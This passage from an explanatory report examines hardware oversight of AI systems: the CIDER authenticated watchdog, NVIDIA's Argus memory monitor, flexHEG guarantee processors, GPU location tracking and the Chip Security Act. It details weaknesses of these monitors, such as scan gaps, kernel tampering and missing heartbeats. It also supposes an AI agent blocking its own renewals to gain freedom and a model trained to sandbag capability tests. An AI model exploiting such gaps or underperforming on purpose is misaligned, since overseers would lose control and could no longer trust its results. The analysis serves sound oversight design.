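2. The startup code looks for a boot ticket, a signed message in which the server approves the installed firmware. The ticket must include a random number that the startup code generated the last time it ran, so an old ticket will not work.
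3. If there is no valid ticket, a recovery program contacts the server and gets either a ticket or new firmware. The device then resets and returns to step 1.
4. If the ticket is valid, the startup code locks itself against changes, starts the watchdog and hands control to the firmware. The firmware cannot stop the watchdog.
5. Before the countdown ends, the firmware gets a fresh random number from the watchdog. It sends this number to the server with an attestation of which firmware the device started.
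6. If the server approves, it signs a deferral ticket that contains the random number and the amount of extra time. The watchdog checks both the number and the signature before extending the countdown.
7. If no valid ticket arrives in time, the watchdog resets the device, which returns to step 1.

An intruder who controls the firmware can refuse to cooperate, but this only triggers a reset. Stealing data from the watchdog does not help either, because the watchdog holds only the server's public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

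CIDER also avoids running trusted and untrusted code side by side. The startup code finishes its work and locks itself before the firmware begins.

The server cannot stop a device immediately. Suppose the watchdog has *r* hours left when the server stops renewing, and each startup allows *t* hours before the first deferral ticket is due. The firmware may already have a boot ticket, which allows one more restart, so the device could keep running for up to *r* + *t* hours, or 28 hours if *r* is 4 and *t* is 24. Xu and colleagues suggest shortening the countdown to compensate.

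The server also needs a basis for refusing tickets. The attestation in step 5 identifies the firmware that started, so an intruder who hijacks approved firmware while it is running may still get tickets. In CIDER, an administrator has to discover the break-in before the server will refuse them. A signed renewal therefore proves only that the server still authorizes the device. A server that checked only the firmware's fingerprint would miss much the same kinds of failure as Toyota's watchdog. For AI oversight, the server could also require recent evidence that the monitor had passed a test.

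### Prototypes and measured costs

Xu and colleagues built CIDER on three small computers that cost about $15, $35 and $240. They put the watchdog on a separate chip that costs less than $3 in bulk and connected it to the main board with two data wires and a reset wire. The watchdog used about 200 lines of control code and 3,600 lines of cryptographic code, which the cryptographic code's developers had mathematically verified.

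CIDER as a whole needs about 23,000 lines of code on the device, because it must be able to download and install new firmware after a break-in. Most of this code never handles data that an intruder could have written. CIDER runs the networking code separately, so a flaw there would not let an intruder change the startup code.

The main cost is a slower startup. The table gives the time in seconds before each device's normal firmware began to run.

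| | HummingBoard Edge ($240) | Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 ($35) | Nucleo-L476RG ($15) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without CIDER | 0.98 | 1.25 | 0.01 |
| With a valid boot ticket | 1.25 | 1.73 | 4.35 |
| Without a boot ticket | 6.42 | 8.61 | 17.50 |
| With a small firmware update to install | 15.60 | 20.80 | 30.20 |

Even with a one-minute countdown, renewals slowed benchmark programs by an average of 0.64% or less. Fetching a ticket took about 0.6 seconds on average, mostly because of the network and the server.

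These results come from small devices. An unexpected reset would be far more disruptive in a data centre, where it could interrupt a training run across thousands of chips. But the firmware can read when its countdown will end, so an AI developer could save the run's progress before the reset.

The watchdog does not have to be a separate chip. Xu and colleagues also built a version inside TrustZone, a protected area of some ARM processors, and a follow-up system called Lazarus uses TrustZone too, according to *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus*. This saves hardware, but the watchdog then depends on the processor's own isolation. Xu and colleagues point out that leaking data would not be enough to defeat the watchdog, because it holds no secrets. An attack that could change protected memory, as Mior did on AMD's processors, might defeat it.

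Xu and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis. An owner could defeat the separate chip by cutting its reset wire, so a regulator could not rely on this design without a tamper-resistant enclosure or regular inspections.

### The price of failing closed

An authenticated watchdog is fail-closed, so a device stops its normal work if it goes too long without a message from the server. A single server outage could therefore stop every device that depends on that server, and so could an attacker who blocked the server's messages.

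Xu and colleagues assume that the server is secure and that attackers cannot block the network indefinitely. They cite a Symantec finding that less than 1% of network-level denial-of-service attacks in the third quarter of 2015 lasted more than 24 hours. That figure is old and does not cover servers that have broken down or been taken over by an intruder. An intruder with the server's signing key could stop the devices and also install their own firmware on all of them.

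A longer countdown makes outages less harmful. Suppose each renewal sets the countdown to *T* hours, and devices renew every *p* hours. When the server fails, each device has between *T* − *p* and *T* hours left. If *T* is 24 and *p* is 4, an outage of less than 20 hours resets no devices, and one of more than 24 hours resets them all. A saved boot ticket allows one more startup, but after that the device cannot start normally until the server returns. Raising *T* gives engineers more time to repair the server but gives an intruder more time on a hijacked device.

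Whether a system should fail closed depends on what happens when it stops. Barr said that resetting the Camry's engine computer at speed would be barely noticeable and safer than stalling the engine. Ganssle notes that a pacemaker may have to restart within a heartbeat.

The system also has to stay in the safe state. Ganssle saw a factory gauge crash while it was using a radioactive source to measure hot steel. Its watchdog correctly closed a lead shutter over the source, but the crashed software kept running and reopened the shutter while a company vice-president had his head in the path of the beam.

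Xu and colleagues propose a "safe mode" for devices that must keep working without the server. In this mode, the device keeps its network connection off and runs a limited program that an intruder cannot change. A lift, for example, could still carry passengers but could not send diagnostic data.

AI systems would need different fallbacks for different jobs. A chatbot can usually stop without much harm, but a system that helps run a hospital or a power grid may need a simpler replacement ready to take over. The fallback should always give an AI agent fewer powers than it normally has. If the fallback kept the agent running with weaker monitoring, the agent could gain freedom by blocking its own renewals.

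## NVIDIA DOCA Argus: watching AI workloads from the network card

A watchdog timer can show that one program is running on time, but not what else is running beside it. NVIDIA designed DOCA Argus to provide that information from a BlueField network card. NVIDIA's catalogue page, *DOCA Argus* (2025), lists four versions, dated from September 2025 to September 2026.

NVIDIA calls Argus the foundation of its security software for AI data centres, but NVIDIA's *DOCA Services* still lists it as "Beta". Twelve of the 16 services listed there have reached general availability.

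### How Argus reads a server's memory

A BlueField card can read and write a server's main memory without involving the server's processor. Ordinary network cards use this ability, called direct memory access, to deliver incoming data, and Argus uses it to inspect the server.

Raw memory is a long series of numbers, so Argus needs a profile, which is a map of how the host's kernel arranges its records. If the record of a running program starts at address *b*, a field in that record, such as the program's name, is at *b* + *k*. The distance *k* is the same on every machine with the same kernel version but may change in the next version. With the wrong profile, Argus would read unrelated data as the program's name.

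Argus works in a loop.

1. It identifies the host's operating system, selects a profile and tests whether the profile fits.
2. It copies selected parts of the host's memory to the card.
3. It decodes them into lists of processes, threads, open files, network connections and loaded programs.
4. It looks for changes and compares each program's hash with a list of approved ones.
5. A policy engine discards what it classes as irrelevant. It reports the rest as events, which record activity, or alerts, which suggest an attack.
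6. Argus waits for an interval that the operator sets, then scans again.

AI applications commonly run in containers, packages that hold a program and the files it needs. Every copy of a container starts from the same image, so Argus can raise an alert when a container runs a program that was not in its image. It also raises one if an approved program starts from an unexpected folder or with unexpected instructions, or if a process appears to be hiding. Since DOCA 3.5.0, operators can give each container its own approved list, according to NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* for that release.

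Argus can miss activity that starts and ends between two scans, although NVIDIA describes this monitoring as real-time. If scans start *T* seconds apart, the chance that one finds a process lasting *d* seconds while it is running is roughly *d*/*T*, provided *d* is less than *T*. With a scan every two seconds, Argus would catch a half-second process running about a quarter of the time, though the process might leave other traces, such as a changed file. An overseer would need to know the scan interval to judge how far to trust a clean record.

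### What Argus can and cannot tell about an AI system

The table draws on the activities listed in the November 2025 edition of NVIDIA's guide and on the release notes for DOCA 3.5.0.

| Question about an AI server | What Argus can report |
|---|---|
| Is an unapproved program running? | An alert, with the program's hash and location |
| Is the server sending out a lot of data? | The volume on each TCP connection, with an alert above a set limit, but not the content |
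| Which commands has an AI agent run? | The programs it started, with their arguments, and commands typed into one common shell, bash |
| What did the model answer? | Nothing |
| What reasoning led to the answer? | Nothing |
| What is in the GPU's memory? | "Key GPU metrics", but no contents |

A model's answer usually passes through the host's main memory on its way to the user. The card could in principle copy the text from there, but Argus has no function for extracting or judging it. GPU metrics might show that a processor was busy when it should have been idle, but not what it was computing.

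Program hashes are also less informative for AI than for most software. Much AI code is written in Python and run by an interpreter, so the hash identifies the interpreter, which is the same for every script. A model's weights are also data, so the hash of the program that loads them does not identify the model. NVIDIA says Argus can help identify models by matching the hashes of container images against public and company inventories. That should work when the weights are part of a known image, but not when the program loads them from separate storage.

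Argus is more useful for watching AI agents, because agents act by starting programs, opening files and making connections. It could show that an agent had launched a network scanner or opened a file unrelated to its task. An alert for an unusually large transfer might also expose the theft of a model's weights. The connection records described in the guide cover only TCP, but AI servers also exchange data through RDMA, a faster method that copies memory directly between machines.

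Argus's shell records come from the command history that bash keeps in its own memory, outside the kernel, and commands can contain passwords or personal data. Collecting them complicates NVIDIA's claim in the guide that Argus protects privacy because it extracts information only from kernel structures. An earlier edition of the guide did not list shell records, so NVIDIA has already widened what Argus collects. The card can read all of the host's memory, so a future version could collect more.

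### What Argus needs from the host and the operator

Argus runs in a container on the card. A container normally restricts what its program can do to the rest of the machine, but both editions of the guide require Argus to run in privileged mode so that it can read the whole host. This mode removes most of those restrictions, so an attacker who took over Argus would gain extensive control of the card.

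The design also makes flaws in Argus's decoding software especially serious, because Argus constantly has to process memory that an intruder on the host can influence. CIDER, the authenticated watchdog system, keeps most of its code away from data that an intruder could have written.

The profile has to match the host's kernel. According to NVIDIA's 2026 description, Argus identifies the kernel and applies the right profile automatically. The November 2025 guide says it should do this, but also includes a manual procedure that operators must repeat after kernel updates. If Argus finds no matching profile, it reports an error. Companies that build their own kernel may be more likely to see this error than those that use a standard version.

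Illumio, a security company whose software uses data from Argus, tells customers to prepare a separate profile for each operating system version. Because each profile works for every machine with that version, an operator can build it on a clean machine instead of relying on a suspect server for a description of its own memory.

Some servers also need a change to the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of memory each plugged-in device can reach. NVIDIA's catalogue says Argus needs no host configuration, but the guide tells operators to put the IOMMU into passthrough mode if the card's reads fail. This mode lets the host's devices reach memory without the usual limits. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service*, a deployment page for a 2026 version, requires passthrough mode for virtual machines, and either passthrough mode or no IOMMU when the operating system runs directly on the hardware.

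This requirement weakens the claim that Argus is independent of the host, because the host's administrator controls a setting that the monitor needs. It also reduces the server's security, since the IOMMU protects against faulty or malicious devices, and relaxing it for the monitor can relax it for other devices too.

Argus writes its alerts to log files on the card, but the guide says it does not send them elsewhere by default. The operator has to enter a destination and run a separate forwarding program. Until then, Argus could detect an intrusion without anyone finding out. The card also replaces old log files as they fill up, so the evidence might be gone before anyone looks for it.

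The guide is not always reliable about what Argus supports. Its November 2025 edition says that NVIDIA had tested Argus on only one hypervisor, KVM, and that it worked only with x86 processors. NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* for the same release lists two more hypervisors and early support for NVIDIA's Arm-based Grace processors. An overseer should ask for a test on the exact combination of hardware and software in use.

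### What happens when Argus stops

Argus reports when it starts, when it cannot collect information and when it shuts down at a user's request. If it stops running before sending its critical error message, the receiver gets no message.

Whether anyone notices depends on what the operator normally forwards. A busy server starts processes and opens files all the time, so if the operator forwards every event, a gap would soon look suspicious. If the operator forwards only alerts, a gap would look normal, because a healthy monitor might send none for weeks.

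The guide lists no heartbeat, meaning a regular message that confirms the service is running. The closest substitute is a periodic summary of open TCP connections, which is off by default. If an operator turns it on, a late summary could serve as an alarm. An on-time summary would show that Argus was still reading connection records, but not that it could still recognise an unapproved program.

Missing messages are hard to detect from the ones that arrive. Each message has a timestamp and a unique identifier, but the guide lists no sequence number. It also lists no digital signature, so the receiver has to trust the card and the forwarding connection. If Argus crashes and restarts, its startup message may be the first sign that it had stopped. Operators can also set Argus to skip its normal shutdown procedure, which presumably skips the shutdown message too.

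The forwarding program runs separately and can fail while Argus is still working. A hardware watchdog can restart the card, and since DOCA 3.2.0 the card reports when the watchdog caused a restart. This helps if the whole card hangs. However, NVIDIA does not describe the watchdog as checking Argus, so the card could keep renewing the watchdog's timer after Argus had stopped.

Argus is fail-open, meaning the host keeps running if Argus alone fails, because Argus only observes it. If the whole card fails, the server also loses the network connection the card provides. DOCA Vault, NVIDIA's service for controlling access to files, relies on Argus to identify the process making each request. NVIDIA's description does not cover what Vault does without that information. If Vault refused all requests, an Argus failure could halt the AI workload, and if it allowed them, the failure would also remove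 Vault's control over file access.

### NVIDIA's claims and BlueField's security record

NVIDIA says attackers cannot tamper with or bypass the security policies that BlueField enforces, even after taking over the host. The strongest support for this claim is a configuration NVIDIA calls Zero Trust mode. In this mode, according to NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2025), the host sees an ordinary network card and cannot access its management functions. Administrators control the card over a separate network, through the card's own baseboard management controller (BMC).

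This is better than a server BMC that accepts commands from the host without a password. But another BMC controls the monitor, and NVIDIA's deployment guide requires every card the system manages to have the same BMC administrator password. Someone who stole that password and reached the management network could control all of those cards.

The guide's claim that Argus remains "invisible to attackers" is true only in that Argus installs no software on the host for an intruder to find or switch off. The card is still visible to the host as a network device, and any IOMMU change is visible in the host's settings.

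Isolation can keep an intruder from altering Argus, but the host's kernel writes most of the records that Argus reads, and an intruder who controls the kernel can change them. NVIDIA therefore goes too far when it calls the host's memory the "authoritative source of truth" about system activity. It evidently expects some tampering, since Argus has an alert for hidden processes.

The performance claims are difficult to assess. The guide describes the monitoring as "zero-overhead", while NVIDIA's 2026 article says "minimal operational overhead". The second description is more plausible because Argus runs on the card's processors instead of the host's, but its reads still use some of the server's memory and interconnect capacity. The article also says that NVIDIA's security software detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than software-only products that install nothing on the host, but it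 doesn't describe the test. Neither document reports how many attacks Argus detects or misses. An overseer would need those figures from a test that NVIDIA did not run, preferably on a server doing real AI work.

Published advisories describe flaws in the card itself. NVD's *CVE-2024-0106 Detail* describes one in BlueField firmware that could let an attacker tamper with data or make the system unavailable. In September 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council warned that a flaw in BlueField's management interface could let an attacker with local access change the configuration without proper authorisation. Its notice, posted on the website of the financial centre ADGM, also covered two flaws in DOCA software that could give an attacker higher privileges.

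In December 2025, Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025122912* (2025) described another flaw in the management interface, which let a local user with high privileges run code. The bulletin rated the severity low, which makes sense if the attacker already administers the device. But if "local" includes an administrator of the host, the flaw matters much more, because the monitor is supposed to withstand attacks by host administrators.

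The most serious of these flaws became public in July 2026. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* gives CVE-2026-65094 a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. A memory error in Virtio-net, a BlueField service that connects the host and its virtual machines to the network, could let an attacker run code. Rankiteo's *NVIDIA* (2026) reports that NVIDIA found the flaw itself and that nobody had reported an attack using it. It advises particular caution where untrusted virtual machines share network resources.

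The flaw was in Virtio-net, a separate service that can run on the same card as Argus. Virtio-net handles traffic from the machines that Argus monitors, so it is part of the boundary that isolates the monitor. NVIDIA rates Virtio-net as generally available, a higher rating than Argus has. An operator who wants a trustworthy monitor should run as few other services on the card as possible.

NVIDIA issued patches on 28 July 2026, according to AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026). Some fixes take longer to reach owners because, like BMC fixes, they come through server makers. Dell did not offer PowerEdge owners a remedy for the two September 2025 DOCA flaws until it published *DSA-2026-119* (2026).

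### Encrypted memory

NVIDIA promotes memory inspection and confidential computing as parts of the same security offering, and SiliconANGLE (2025) covered both in one report on NVIDIA's tools for AI agents. But the two conflict when applied to the same memory, because Argus has to read that memory from outside and a trusted execution environment (TEE) hides it from outside readers.

The guide says Argus can inspect ordinary virtual machines but does not mention confidential ones. Argus almost certainly cannot inspect a confidential virtual machine's private memory in the usual way, because the processor blocks a network card from that memory just as it blocks a GPU. At best, the card would receive encrypted data that no profile could decode. The kernel records Argus needs are in that private memory.

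Argus could still monitor the host around a confidential virtual machine. It might detect an unapproved program on the host or a change to the software that manages virtual machines. The card could also measure and filter the virtual machine's network traffic if that traffic passed through it. But an AI agent inside the virtual machine could start an unapproved program without Argus recording it.

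A monitor could instead run inside the confidential virtual machine, with attestation used to check that it was loaded. It could then read the kernel's records, but it would share an operating system with the workload, which is the weakness Argus is meant to avoid. It would also depend on the TEE's attestation, which researchers have forged.

The virtual machine's owner could instead agree to share memory with the card. The owner would first want proof of which firmware the card was running, and DOCA 3.5.0 adds a way for the host to request attestation from a BlueField-3 card over their internal connection. But this attestation would not establish who controls the card, and if the cloud provider does, sharing memory gives the provider a way to read the data the owner bought a confidential virtual machine to protect.

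A company that uses Argus to watch its own AI agents can avoid the conflict by running them in ordinary virtual machines, since it doesn't need to hide their memory from itself. A cloud provider with outside customers has to choose between promising them that nobody outside their virtual machines can read the memory and promising a regulator that Argus is checking every program inside.

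## Guarantee processors and chip tracking: oversight built into AI hardware

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed way to check a customer's work without exposing it to the cloud provider or a regulator. A supervisor chip would examine the work inside a sealed enclosure and release only a signed conclusion, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops a concept by co-author David Dalrymple. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the report and two companions, including Petrie and Aarne's study describing the guarantee processor.

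FlexHEGs are still a proposal, but NVIDIA has begun using ordinary software to check where its chips are, and the US Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking.

### Inside the enclosure

The enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor, which would sit between the chip and everything outside. An attacker would have to get through the enclosure wall before connecting the cheap devices that researchers used against trusted execution environments (TEEs).

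Data leaving the enclosure would need encryption, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would take about 75 operations per byte. An NVIDIA H100 can send 900 billion bytes a second to other GPUs and perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so encrypting that data would take roughly 3% of its computing capacity. Encrypting its memory traffic would take about 11%, which is another reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure.

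Sensors in the enclosure would detect a breach. For example, the electrical resistance of a fine conductive mesh in the wall changes if someone cuts it. If the sensors detected a breach, the device would erase its secrets, including the key it uses to sign its statements. A battery would keep the sensors working if someone disconnected the power.

The response could also destroy the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest a surge from charged capacitors, which engineers could add to existing designs. Manufacturers could instead build thousands of tiny one-way switches into new chips. Triggering the switches would make the chip permanently unusable. The most experimental option is a coating of nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy circuits.

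The guarantee processor also has to determine whether a workload follows the rules. Detailed logs would give human auditors the most information, but they could reveal trade secrets. Automatic scanning for suspicious patterns would reveal less, but a developer could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed. Another option is to require developers to use an approved software framework that doesn't offer forbidden operations.

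Another option is for developers to declare each operation and for the guarantee processor to recompute a random sample of the results. If a share *f* of the results is false and the processor checks *n* of them, its chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the results are false, checking 500 of them gives a more than 99% chance of catching at least one false result. The guarantee processor could therefore be much less powerful than the chip it supervises. Petrie and Aarne think a guarantee processor would be useful if it could repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell GPU.

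### Counting computation across many chips

The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is a rough guide to its capabilities, and some American and European rules refer to it. A company could hide a large training run by describing it as several unrelated smaller ones. Petrie and Aarne propose a count that travels with the data, which would reveal that the smaller runs are connected.

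1. Each AI chip restarts to clear any leftover data. Its guarantee processor creates a new identifier for the session and sets its count to zero.
2. While the chip works, the guarantee processor counts its operations.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its log. The log lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with a separate count for each.
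4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any chips missing from its own log. If both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.
5. When a finished model leaves the system, the guarantee processor signs a certificate containing the log. The sum of the counts is the total computation.

The separate counts prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message carried only a total, B's message would carry 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate counts, A's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

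A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that chips normally exchange. A full record of every operation would be much harder to store, because for 100,000 chips it would grow by about a gigabyte a second.

A developer could try to reset the count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as new data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor would record a hash of all incoming data. The developer could use the data only after an auditor confirmed that it came from people, or after a waiting period. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations and the waiting period for outside data were three months, a developer who chained runs together would need well over two years to reach 10²⁷.

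The accuracy of the total depends on the accuracy of each chip's own count. If the guarantee processor reads that count from the AI chip's performance counters, it relies on the AI chip to report correctly. It could estimate the count from power use instead, but less precisely. The log may also miss work, such as failed attempts to generate training examples, if the chips that did it never passed on a result.

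### Who would hold the update keys

AI development changes quickly, so the rules in a guarantee processor would need updates, and whoever approved those updates would control the chips. Petrie and colleagues leave open who that would be, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a group of states.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that the device accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. Changing a number within an agreed range could require fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. An update could also change who approves later updates, so a large enough coalition could vote out the other members.

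Suppose five governments hold keys and any four can approve an update. An attacker would need four keys to install malicious rules, but any two governments could block every update by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or stop working. In that case, two governments could shut down all the chips by withholding their signatures.

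Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider keeping existing rules in force longer when the approvers disagree, with a baseline set of rules as a fallback. This would make a shutdown less likely, but the governments would have to agree on the baseline before the chips went into service.

### The resemblance to Intel's Management Engine

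The guarantee processor sounds like Intel's Management Engine, a small computer that has deep access to its host and runs firmware the owner can't freely replace. Petrie and Aarne cite the engine as a related processor, but describe it as closed-source and obfuscated. They would instead publish the guarantee processor's design and code. It would be smaller and simpler than an AI chip, so its manufacturer could publish the design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets.

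Outsiders would also need to know that the chips they received matched the published design. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. If someone had altered 1% of the chips, scanning 300 would find at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. This works well against a cheat who needs thousands of altered chips for a secret training run, but it would do little to catch someone who altered only one or two.

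Openness would not rule out flaws, as OpenBMC showed, or give the Management Engine's critics the off switch they wanted.

Rival states might distrust even a published design, because its creators could have hidden a subtle weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could build the enclosures for each other's chips, which would give each bloc a reason to make enclosures the other could not open. They don't recommend this for the guarantee processor itself, because a deliberate flaw in its licensing system might let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

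### What exists and what still needs research

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add guarantees to AI hardware. Software is the quickest to deploy, while hardware built into the chip offers the best security.

| Approach | What engineers can build on | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software in a TEE | Early systems that produce signed records of training | A way to stop developers from running other software |
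| New firmware for existing parts | Programmable processors on AI chips and network cards | The manufacturer's help and better protection against tampering at startup |
| Hardware added to existing servers | A prototype that measures power use | An enclosure that stops an attacker from separating the supervisor from the AI chip |
| Hardware built into new AI chips | Open-source security chip designs | The manufacturer's help and several years of development |

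Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies plan to build many data centres before 2030. Built-in hardware could not have met that date. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to fall out of use in frontier AI. If manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the new chips would have replaced the old ones between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

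The enclosure is probably the hardest part to build. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell small security devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. But an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out through the wall without giving an attacker a way in. Repairs are another problem, because opening the enclosure to replace a failed part would defeat its purpose. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device.

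Petrie and colleagues also want the guarantee processor to confirm the results of tests of a model's abilities. A developer could train a model to do badly on these tests, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult open problem to prevent. No monitor on the chip can determine some things, such as a user's intent. If a model searches a program for security flaws, the computation looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

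FlexHEGs would also cover only the chips fitted with them, so an international agreement would need a register of AI chips and the factories that make them, and intelligence agencies would need to look for secret data centres. Petrie and colleagues are still confident that some version of the system is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

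NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, in service since 2026, is far simpler than a flexHEG. A read-only program on the host, called an agent, reports on the server's GPUs but can't change their settings or turn them off. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs.

Fleet Intelligence began as an opt-in service. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool at neoclouds outside the United States, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes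 a similar condition in Southeast Asia, where cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

Fleet Intelligence collects some information that the GPU signs and some that only the host reports. On newer GPUs, the agent can request a signed integrity check. Someone who controls the host can block this check but can't alter its result, though they can alter the unsigned readings.

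| Information | Where it comes from | What a dishonest operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the GPU is genuine and its firmware is intact | A statement signed by the GPU, on newer models | Withhold the statement |
| How the GPU is being used | The agent on the host | Change the figures |
| Where the server appears to be on the network | The host and its network connection | Route traffic through another location |
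| How long a reply takes | The server that sent the request | Add delay, but not remove it |

For export controls, the GPU's location matters most. EconoTimes reports that Fleet Intelligence assesses it from server data and communication delays. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply over fibre arrives *t* milliseconds after the request, whatever sent it is at most 100*t* kilometres away, since the signal travels both ways. A slow reply is weak evidence of distance, because congestion or a deliberate delay could explain it.

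A fast reply proves that the GPU is nearby only if the GPU itself signs a fresh, unpredictable number sent with the request. If the host's software could answer without the GPU, an operator could leave the server in place and ship the GPUs elsewhere.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not always Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

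A smuggler could also stop running the agent. The GPU would keep working, because the agent has no control over it, and NVIDIA would have to notice the missing reports and investigate. A flexHEG could block the chip from running until it had confirmed the chip's location.

Knowing a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. A Chinese company could rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet without moving any hardware. Martin reports that NVIDIA also plans to apply new US rules on remote access to GPU servers worldwide.

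NVIDIA makes the GPUs, signs their firmware and supplies the tracking service, so a regulator using Fleet Intelligence would have to trust NVIDIA at every stage. NVIDIA is also creating the post of compliance chief, who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The new post may improve how NVIDIA handles the reports, but it doesn't give outsiders an independent way to check them.

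### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced US chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports location checks, argues that the US export control agency can't keep up with smuggling on this scale.

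The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. It defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Electronic location checks would count, as would periodic inspections of the place where the chips are supposed to be. The Commerce Department would choose among these mechanisms.

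The department would have up to a year after the act became law to require a mechanism for covered chips sent abroad, but it could require only techniques that were already feasible when the act became law. The department therefore probably could not require a full flexHEG, and a program that runs on the host, like Fleet Intelligence, could probably satisfy the law.

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move evidence first. She also considers the deadlines far too long. The Commerce Department could address both problems by inspecting without notice and acting ahead of the deadlines.

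The industry's main objection was that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA representatives had said in private technical discussions that of course the company could do it.

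Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm the account. Foster supports the bill, so his recollection alone is limited evidence. But less than three weeks later, NVIDIA announced that it would require location checks at neoclouds outside the United States, which makes it hard to argue that such checks are infeasible. The association may still be right to doubt how well the checks would work against determined smugglers.

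The bill's supporters have tried to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding chip security to the House version, starting with a government assessment of possible mechanisms. By July, Senate negotiators planned to include the Chip Security Act and two related export control bills in their version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

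On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support for the three chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval negotiators needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three in the defense bill.

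As of 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not law, and the negotiators were expected to publish the defence bill within days. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in the same piece that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending.

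### The dispute over kill switches

In July 2025, two months after US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator asked whether the chip contained a backdoor, a hidden way to gain access to it. NVIDIA denied that it did, and nobody has published evidence of one.

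The following month, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly against building backdoors or kill switches into chips. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. Reber called such features permanent flaws that attackers could exploit. He compared them to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. It let the authorities decrypt users' messages, and researchers found weaknesses in it. Reber did not object to optional software for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls it.

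The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends the security argument to location checks, which it says could endanger the systems the chips run. This concern is fair, since any new code can have flaws. But a read-only location check gives an attacker much less power than a kill switch, and the committee's version of the act would also allow inspections, which add no code to the chip.

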